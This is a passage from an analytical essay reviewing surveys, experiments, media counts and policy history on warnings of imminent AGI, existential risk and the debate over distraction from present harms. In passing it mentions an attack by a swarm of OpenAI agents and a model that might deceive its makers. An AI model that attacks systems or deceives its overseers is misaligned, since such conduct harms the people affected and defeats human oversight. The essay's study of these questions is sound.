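Menon and Zhang suggested that participants may have found 2060 more credible than a date two years away. Disbelief could cancel or even reverse the effect of nearness. For example, a reader's worry might be 8 out of 10 if they were sure that AI would replace workers in 2026, and 5 out of 10 if they were sure it would happen in 2060. If they give the first forecast a 1 in 4 chance of being right and the second a 1 in 2 chance, their worry might be 2 out of 10 after reading about 2026 and 2.5 after reading about 2060. The experiment didn't test how credible people find expert forecasts, so this explanation is only a guess.

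Another explanation is that people had already made up their minds. The researchers called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", and UC Merced reports that the texts did little to change participants' estimates of when job losses would happen. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of telling people a date, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they believed it. Someone convinced that AI will replace them next year might well want different policies.

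If a near date fails to persuade people because they don't believe it, it could become more persuasive as AI improves and the date sounds less far-fetched. If it fails because their views are settled, repeating it won't help campaigners much even then. Zhang's 2022 paper *No Rage Against the Machines* had already provided evidence that the threat of automation doesn't change policy preferences, so the null result on policy was not a complete surprise.

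The experiment was also limited to texts about jobs, and extinction may affect people differently. Participants read a single text once, whereas someone who follows the news may see the same forecast from many sources over several years. The survey also took place before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) polled Americans in March 2026, and 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 8% said it was slower. Those 51% might find a date two years away easier to believe than Menon and Zhang's participants did.

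### Which warnings people find compelling

Campaigners can change the subject of a warning instead of its date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

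Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of the public, and came only fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaigning agency and a think tank. They wanted to know what would mobilise people, and their paper recommends a strategy that their own organisations could carry out. But they had no obvious reason to want existential risk to rank last. They count themselves among the people moved to act by early warnings of "mortal danger", and they hope that laws prompted by everyday harms will also protect against catastrophe.

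A bigger problem is that this kind of test only ranks messages by preference. The message in last place might still persuade many people who saw it alone, and the winner might persuade hardly anyone. People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. And with only three messages per theme, one badly written message can drag down the average. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality scored very poorly. Without it, the theme's average would have been around zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

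The test also didn't compare a near extinction with a distant one. Trippenbach and colleagues interpret the result as showing that people struggle to keep their attention on "diffuse or long-term threats". But people who expect superintelligence in 2028 don't think of extinction as a long-term threat, and the ranking doesn't show whether adding that date would have helped. The researchers suspect it wouldn't. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover, and that a poor grasp of exponential growth makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. They admit that they borrowed these explanations from other fields and haven't tested them on AI.

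Their focus groups help explain Menon and Zhang's results. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Someone who thinks this way could hear that AI will replace them in two years, become very worried, and sign up for a course without wanting any new law.

### Texts that changed people's answers

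Larger changes in what a text claims can affect people's politics, at least briefly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some of them read one of three versions of a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic version warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

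Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The statements changed these shares as follows:

| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |

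The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention, but it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition, which only about 3% of all participants did. It also didn't clearly move them towards particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. In the meantime, there had been an American election and the German government had fallen.

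Battiston and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Menon and Zhang's finding that policy preferences didn't change, but differences between the studies may explain this. The politician in Battiston and colleagues' study promised a policy as well as describing a threat, and the promise may have caused some of the effect. The clearest effect was also on a general question about whether politicians should do something, whereas Menon and Zhang asked about specific policies.

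Menon and Zhang could have failed to detect a modest effect of any single date. If one of their texts had raised support for a policy from 64% to 70.7%, as the pessimistic statement did for intervention, comparing its readers with the control group would have missed the effect about 30% of the time, with 610 people in each group. If all three texts had raised support by that much, comparing all their readers with the control group would have missed it only about 15% of the time, so the pooled result makes an average effect of that size on policy support unlikely.

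Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested warnings about extinction, which neither of the other experiments covered. For her dissertation, which she shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, she gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three articles explaining how rapidly advancing AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One was purely frightening, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope.

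The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of people who read no article. It also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences between the articles weren't significant.

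Johanna's analysis suggests why the frightening article was no better than the hopeful one at raising support for regulation. Fear made people more favourable to regulation, but so did believing that regulation would work, and the hopeful article conveyed that belief better. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which fits the idea that people discount alarming forecasts. A very near date could have both disadvantages, since it may sound less believable and leave less time for any remedy to work.

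Johanna herself urges caution about these results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical methods. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, pointed out that she used only one article for each emotional tone, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. Still, her study suggests that warnings about extinction can change people's views, even if people favor warnings about jobs when they have to choose between the two.

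### When the public expects AGI

A near date can only surprise people who expected a later one, and many Americans expected powerful AI fairly soon long before the recent boom. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a pilot for an American survey published in January 2019. The median estimates in the pilot were a 44% chance that by 2027 machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and a 62% chance that they would by 2037. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the median forecast for AGI in American survey data from 2023 was only two years away. If Menon and Zhang's participants had similar expectations, the 2030 text would have given some of them a later date than they expected.

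Other surveys have had very different results. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) found that only 28.4% of 1,026 Swedes expected AGI at all, and most of those who did thought it was more than 20 years away. The countries and questions differ, and many people may be answering with little thought. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, only half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term impacts with some frequency.

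Questions about a specific ability avoid some of the confusion over definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a spring 2026 survey on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, using METR's measure of task length. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

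The public's answers for the near future were much closer to everyone else's. They expected AI to go from 1.5-hour tasks in April, when the survey began, to three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which is one doubling in about eight months. The experts expected 3.4 hours. At the public's pace, going from three hours to eight would take less than one and a half more doublings, or about another year, yet the public's median date for eight hours was more than ten years later. These are medians from separate questions, and people may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But the gap looks like the trouble with exponential growth that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, and someone who has that trouble might accept next year's forecast and still find *AI 2027* absurd.

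People can expect upheaval from AI without being given a date for AGI. In a 2026 Change Research poll, *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, 70% of respondents expected AI to make their lives significantly different within five years, and 34% expected them to be "very different".

### Worry, priorities and cause

Support for regulating AI is already so high that a nearer date may not raise it much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though few people would probably oppose one in a survey. The message-testing firm Engagious (2026) found that people supported six different AI policies, including government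 testing and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. So campaigners may not need to convince people that catastrophe is near to win support for such policies.

Getting voters to treat AI as a priority is harder than getting them to worry about it. In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, a quarter of voters thought AI could lead to human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Discussing the results, Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that such dangers stay theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. This suggests that experiments on AGI timelines should measure how people rank AI against issues like inflation or healthcare, as well as how worried they are, since a nearer date could raise AI's priority without changing people's opinions of the risk.

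Worry about AI has risen recently. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the increase in worry may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

The polls can't show whether *AI 2027*, which appeared in the same month as the earlier poll, caused the rise. In those eleven months people also used better AI products, read about layoffs and argued about data centres, and there was no similar population that missed the forecasts to compare them with. People who were already worried could also have sought out alarming predictions, so a link between forecasts and worry wouldn't show that the forecasts caused it. Even asking the same people twice wouldn't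 fully solve this, because those who heard a forecast would probably differ from those who didn't in how closely they followed AI.

Polling since 2023 makes a simple link between forecasts and worry less plausible. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while prominent people in the industry kept predicting AGI within a few years. The share then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

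## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from harms AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job losses. Critics raised this concern repeatedly in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries race to develop it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial argued that this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute described industry leaders' open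 letters as "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

Later critics have broadened the charge. Mueller calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that the futures in them are mostly "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have compared with the real agonies of the present. They also argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so resources spent on one possible future must come from another future or from a present problem.

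In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) also complain that stories about AI's future narrow the range of policies that seem possible. They compared one manifesto from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to accelerate; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms. Each manifesto presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. Because this criticism applies to DAIR too, it isn't a reason to single out warnings of extinction.

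These arguments are stronger together than any one of them is alone. Attention can move away from present harms even if nobody stops caring about bias. Reporters and officials are short of time, and extinction is a more dramatic subject than a biased hiring tool, especially when it is predicted to be two years away. When they look for experts on extinction, they mostly find people who build AI. Officials then write rules for systems that don't exist yet, while companies keep selling their current ones.

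Limited attention alone doesn't prove that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 of its 100 hours on AI, all on present harms, and then decides to spend 10 hours on extinction. Present harms lose one hour if the committee takes that time evenly from all its work, and all ten if it takes it from its existing work on AI. But if the warnings persuade it to spend 30 hours on AI altogether, present harms could gain ten.

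The hypothesis is really four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms. Experiments can test this.
- The press covers present harms less. Testing this takes counts of articles, and some estimate of what journalists would otherwise have written.
- Money and expertise move away from present harms, which grant and career records could reveal.
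- Lawmakers neglect present harms. The evidence would come from hearings, staffing and bills.

### Individual concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe draws individuals' attention from present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

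In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

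Hoes and Gilardi then asked about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the February experiment, they asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that answers might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

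The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's answers. Running many tests will produce some impressive results by chance, so the last column gives p-values corrected for this. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
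| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven results for present harms are increases, though only one is significant. In February, the existential headlines raised people's view of AI's capability to cause present harms about two-thirds as much as their view of its capability to cause existential ones. Distraction would have the opposite effect. People who have just read that AI might wipe out humanity may also find it easier to believe that AI can mislead voters.

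The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a drop, since bias might seem less serious beside extinction. The June experiment didn't reproduce it. But the uncorrected p-value in June was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between a drop of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A large drop therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction.

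People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, even after reading about catastrophe.

Participants didn't have to choose between risks in these ratings. They could give both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, whereas a voter has only one vote and a donor can't give the same $50 twice. The earlier experiments did include a ranking and a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings. They also showed participants the headlines only once.

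Hoes and Gilardi also did not design their headlines to test the effect of a nearer date, for instance by telling one group that a catastrophe was two years away and another that it was forty. Menon and Zhang did vary the date, but their texts were about jobs. Neither experiment shows whether an imminent catastrophe distracts people from present harms more than a distant one.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat the experiments as evidence that talk of catastrophe does not distract individuals from present harms, but consider its effects on public agendas, funding, expertise and regulation an open question. This seems right, because a minister can drop a bill on biased hiring tools even if voters are as worried about those tools as before.

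### What newspapers cover

The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports on a paper in which academic ethicists blame journalists, as well as technology leaders, for drawing public attention away from present risks. They argue that reporters do this when they invite predictions of disaster. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a study of British news, describes how outlets shape expectations of AI through the sources they choose and the comparisons they offer. But finding out whether present harms lose coverage as a result requires measuring how much coverage they get.

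Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) report the largest count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to extract and summarise the harms in them. Societal risks accounted for 50.6% and existential risks for 7.24%.

This limits how much mentions of existential risk could have displaced mentions of other harms. Even if every mention of existential risk had replaced a mention of another harm, removing them would have raised the other harms from 92.76% of the total to 100%, an increase of about 8%. That is not negligible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophe dominated the news.

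However, a count like this gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, and ministers are more likely to see the front page. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news sites. The sample ends six months before *AI 2027* appeared, so it shows little about the effect of the most recent short timelines.

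Present harms also compete with one another for attention. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and colleagues compared outlets in six countries, using categories from an MIT repository of AI risks. Right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones gave most to socioeconomic and environmental risks. A newspaper's politics may explain why it ignores biased algorithms better than its interest in extinction does.

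In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The coverage was cautious in tone and emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures, which gives a baseline for judging what changed in 2023. Their count of articles from 2010 to 2024 shows that AI coverage peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. Both sides of the debate could cite correct figures about this surge, because the number of articles about present harms could rise even while their share of coverage fell.

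In *Expecting AGI*, Dominic Watters of the University of Sussex sets out to identify what kinds of expectations about AGI American national newspapers print, how often they print them, how these have changed, and what makes AGI seem credible. He argues that this discourse presents AGI as urgent and inevitable, and that it "displaces present deliberation in favour of futures defined by a small number of actors". His conference abstract gives no counts to support this conclusion. Even with counts, articles about AGI could show only how urgent the newspapers make it sound, not what they would have printed instead. Investigating that would require tracking their coverage of present harms over the same years.

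### Where money and experts go

The fullest check of whether talk of catastrophe diverts resources from present harms dates from late 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than before. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The fall for copyright means little, because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

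Grants for work on present harms followed a similar pattern. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's grants to DAIR rose from about $0.33 million a year to $0.55 million. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

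Funding for work on present harms didn't disappear in 2023, but grants can rise and still be smaller than they would have been without the interest in extinction. For example, two similar groups of foundations might each spend $10 million a year on present harms. One group becomes interested in extinction and raises its spending on present harms to $12 million. The other doesn't, and raises its spending to $15 million. Anyone looking only at the first group would see 20% growth and dismiss the distraction hypothesis, even though the group's new interest may have reduced its spending on present harms by $3 million. Nobody seems to have published this kind of comparison, or to have repeated the 2023 check for 2025 or 2026.

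There is even less evidence about whether talk of catastrophe draws expertise away from present harms. Salvaggio argues that AGI distracts researchers from better-defined goals, and cites a poll by an association of AI researchers in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. But the question was about building AGI, so a researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe might well have answered the same way. The poll also measured what researchers think their field should do, which doesn't show whether any of them have changed what they work on.

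Bareis and colleagues show that research on existential risk has a narrow base. Computer scientists and a few analytic philosophers wrote most of the papers they reviewed, and almost none of the papers discussed the chips, ownership or politics on which AI depends. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but it supports the distraction hypothesis only if their authors would otherwise have worked on present harms. The philosophers might instead have written about subjects unrelated to AI, such as free will.

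### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument so that readers can check each step. Most of them are philosophers, and one, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose campaigning gives it a stake in the answer. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation; (c) companies frame public debate around future risks; and (d) political leaders focus their bills on future AI.
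2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that such talk distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms:

| Effect | Does it exist? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
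|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hype and investment | Yes | No evidence | Not established |
| (b) Executives dominate | Partly | Their existing power is a likelier cause | It could |
| (c) Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence | Probably not | To some extent |
| (d) Bills focus on future AI | Evidence from 2024 suggests not | Probably not | In principle |

They are most persuasive on investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. On executives, they note that tobacco and energy companies have long dominated policy discussions in their fields, usually by playing down risks.

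Their evidence on how companies frame the debate is weaker. They cite the head of Google, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", but a company that apologises for an embarrassing product may still prefer to talk to legislators about the distant future. Their main example on lawmaking is also narrow, covering one state in one year. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which shows that a politician can hear a great deal about catastrophe and still act on present harms.

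The reconstruction also requires critics to show more than they need to. Its first premise is false if any one of the four effects is missing, but a critic could claim only that talk of existential risk has at least one of them and that any one is enough to distract from present harms. For example, someone who thinks executives crowd other people out of the discussion doesn't need to believe anything about investment.

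That more modest argument still depends on the second premise, which fails as a general rule because the same measure can sometimes reduce both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for *TIME*, argue that addressing current problems could also help to prevent extinction. A rule that lets outsiders inspect AI models, for example, could reveal both bias and dangerous capabilities. Swoboda and colleagues concede that other measures do compete. Cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data may do little to stop a superintelligence. So premise 1 lacks support, especially for (c) and (d), and premise 2 is true only of some policies. The argument therefore doesn't prove that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers, though such talk may still sometimes do so.

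A nearer date for AGI could support either side of this debate. If AGI is two years away, the companies and models that cause present harms are also the ones people fear will cause a catastrophe, so the same inspector can check for both. But an agency with 20 staff and two years to prepare may assign everyone to preventing catastrophe.

Some critics wrongly treat promises of AGI and warnings about it as the same thing. Bareis and colleagues say that ties among JD Vance, Andreessen and another investor, Peter Thiel, helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Yet Andreessen called people who warn about AI naive or self-interested, and Oldenburg and Papyshev chose his manifesto to represent their opponents. If his influence has led officials to neglect bias, opposition to regulation is a much more likely reason than fear of extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev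 are more cautious than Bareis and colleagues, and say it is unclear how any of the three stories reaches policymakers.

### How likely must a catastrophe be?

Even if talk of catastrophe does draw some attention from present harms, that might be justified. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that a risk can deserve serious attention even when it is improbable. The title of his paper, *Big bang, low bar*, is his slogan for a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

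Price argues that someone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction has to meet a much higher standard of proof than someone who wants to examine it. Hospitals and courts already reason this way. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is worse, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price accuses Nature of ignoring this higher standard when it dismissed the concerns of leading scientists as "fearmongering".

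Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, but NASA engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. He suggests commercial aviation as a better standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about 1 in 10 million per flight. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could destroy humanity.

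It is indeed crude, because there is no obvious equivalent of a flight. The limit might apply to each new model, each year or the whole development of AGI, and these are very different standards. But we can still see what it implies. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to

8,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 800

expected deaths. Leaving aside future generations, a present harm that was certain to kill 1,000 people would then deserve more attention than extinction. At 5%, the median estimate in a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the expected toll is 400 million, and hardly any present harm from AI could compete. Price's rule can put extinction on the agenda, but how much of the agenda it should take up depends on the probability.

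Critics would probably reply that the probability assigned to a near-term catastrophe has no basis. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that we should be more sceptical of such a catastrophe because, sixty years after Good described an intelligence explosion, none of its prerequisites has appeared, including AI that improves itself and AI that strategically pursues its own goals. By contrast, the paper says, the harms from lost work, bias and concentrated power are already demonstrable.

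Absence of evidence does count for something, but it may not count for much. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040. If it will, there is a 70% chance that we would have seen no warning signs by 2025, because they might appear only in the last few years. If it won't, that chance is 95%. Seeing no signs should then lower our estimate to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

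These figures are invented, but for the lack of warning signs to lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 1 in 10 million, it would have to be about a million times more likely if no catastrophe were coming than if one were.

The paper also appeared before the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents, and before Google DeepMind's chief credited recursive self-improvement with some of the company's gains. Neither event shows that extinction is likely, but critics can no longer say there are no signs at all.

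Bareis and colleagues have a better reply, which is that such events should not be given numbers at all, because a precise figure makes a guess look objective and its author look like an expert. Price answers that risk managers often have to work with rough and contested judgements, and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. But he acknowledges that those engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built AGI.

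Price also faces the objection that high enough stakes can justify any precaution, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging when the probabilities are tiny. He replies that we should rely on experts to say which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Kak's complaint about who counts as an expert applies here too. A computer scientist may be qualified to judge whether a model could deceive its makers, but not whether governments would let it run a power grid.

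Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk together and calls the polarisation between the two camps an unnecessary distraction. His argument is still compatible with the distraction hypothesis, because attention to one risk can reduce attention to another even when both deserve it.

### Data that would test the hypothesis

Only the claim about individual concern has had a direct experimental test, and the results count against a large, immediate effect. A better experiment would ask participants to divide a fixed sum between preventing extinction and reducing present harms. Beforehand, researchers would tell one group that experts fear a catastrophe by 2028 and another that experts fear one by 2060. A comparison group would read about AI without any mention of catastrophe. If the 2028 group gave less to present harms than the 2060 group, that would be evidence that the near date itself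 distracts people from those harms.

Researchers have counted the stories newspapers printed but haven't tested what they left out. Front pages and evening news bulletins would suit such a test because their size is fixed, so every story on extinction displaces something else. Researchers could take a prominent warning, such as the publication of *AI 2027*, and compare outlets that covered it heavily with similar outlets that barely mentioned it. If the hypothesis is right, coverage of present harms should fall in the first group relative to the second over the following weeks.

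The evidence on money and expertise consists mostly of trends up to 2023. Grant records could be used to compare foundations that began funding work on extinction risk with those that didn't. Career records could show whether people who now work on catastrophic risks used to work on present harms, but not what the youngest of them would have done otherwise.

Lawmaking provides examples on both sides, but there has been no systematic test. American states would suit one because they have similar institutions and many are writing AI laws at the same time. Researchers could compare states where legislators introduced a bill on catastrophic risk with similar states where they didn't, and count the hearings, staff hours and new laws devoted to deepfakes or biased hiring in each. Legislators who worry about one danger from AI may also worry about others, so researchers would also have to compare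 the same states before and after the bill appeared.

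## Whether claims of imminent AGI have changed policy

Since 2023, governments have often made decisions about AI soon after somebody warned that powerful AI was near. The order of events proves little by itself, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each decision:

1. Did the decision-makers cite the claim?
2. Did the decision come after the claim, and did it do what the people making the claim wanted?
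3. Would another cause have been enough?
4. Does the measure make sense only if AGI is near?

Citations of AGI forecasts are easy to check, but they are weak evidence that the forecasts changed policy. Politicians often choose a policy first and look for an authority afterwards, and they may also act on a forecast without citing it because it would sound too strange in a speech. The most important question is whether other causes would have produced the same policy without the warnings, but nobody can settle it because we can't rerun 2023. A measure's design gives some evidence of the motive behind it. A legislator who is angry about electricity prices and one who expects superintelligence in 2028 may both vote for an AI bill, but only the second concern is a reason to limit how fast AI can improve.

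These questions are about the date. A government can respond to a warning of extinction without accepting that AGI is a few years away.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for an immediate six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bareis and colleagues quote its warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, a single 22-word sentence signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. Neither document gave a year for AGI. Although the letter called for an immediate pause, it said only that nonhuman minds might "eventually" replace us.

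Officials responded quickly to the statement. Eight days after it came out, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. Within two weeks, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed steps towards global governance of AI, which Fisher and Severini read as a direct response to the statement. Guterres said the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Sunak's summit took place in November at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

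Governments took up the warnings of extinction, but none ordered the pause that the letter asked for, and the laboratories went on training larger models. Governments instead held meetings, appointed advisers and set up institutes to test AI models, first in Britain and the United States. Just before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government.

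The release of ChatGPT could account for much of this by itself. Britain had already set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, when hardly anyone in politics was talking about AGI. ChatGPT's popularity explains less well why the summit was mainly about the dangers of the most capable models rather than, for example, copyright or biased hiring tools. The letter and the statement probably affected the choice of subject more than the decision to act on AI.

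Fisher and Severini add that Guterres presented the statement as the shared view of experts and did not mention how deeply they disagreed. An official who had heard about that disagreement might have chosen a different subject.

None of these measures depended on AGI being near. An institute that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is useful even if progress stops. Von der Leyen told the parliament that AI was moving faster than its developers had expected, but a government can believe that without any view on when AGI will arrive.

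SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, came closer to depending on what AI would soon be able to do. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it, and that it would have introduced mandatory safety tests and legal liability. The bill, which the governor vetoed, was aimed at harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Regulating such models in 2024 would have had little point if nobody could build them before 2060.

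### The race with China

The same forecast can also be a reason to develop AGI faster. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and its first recommendation in November 2024 was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

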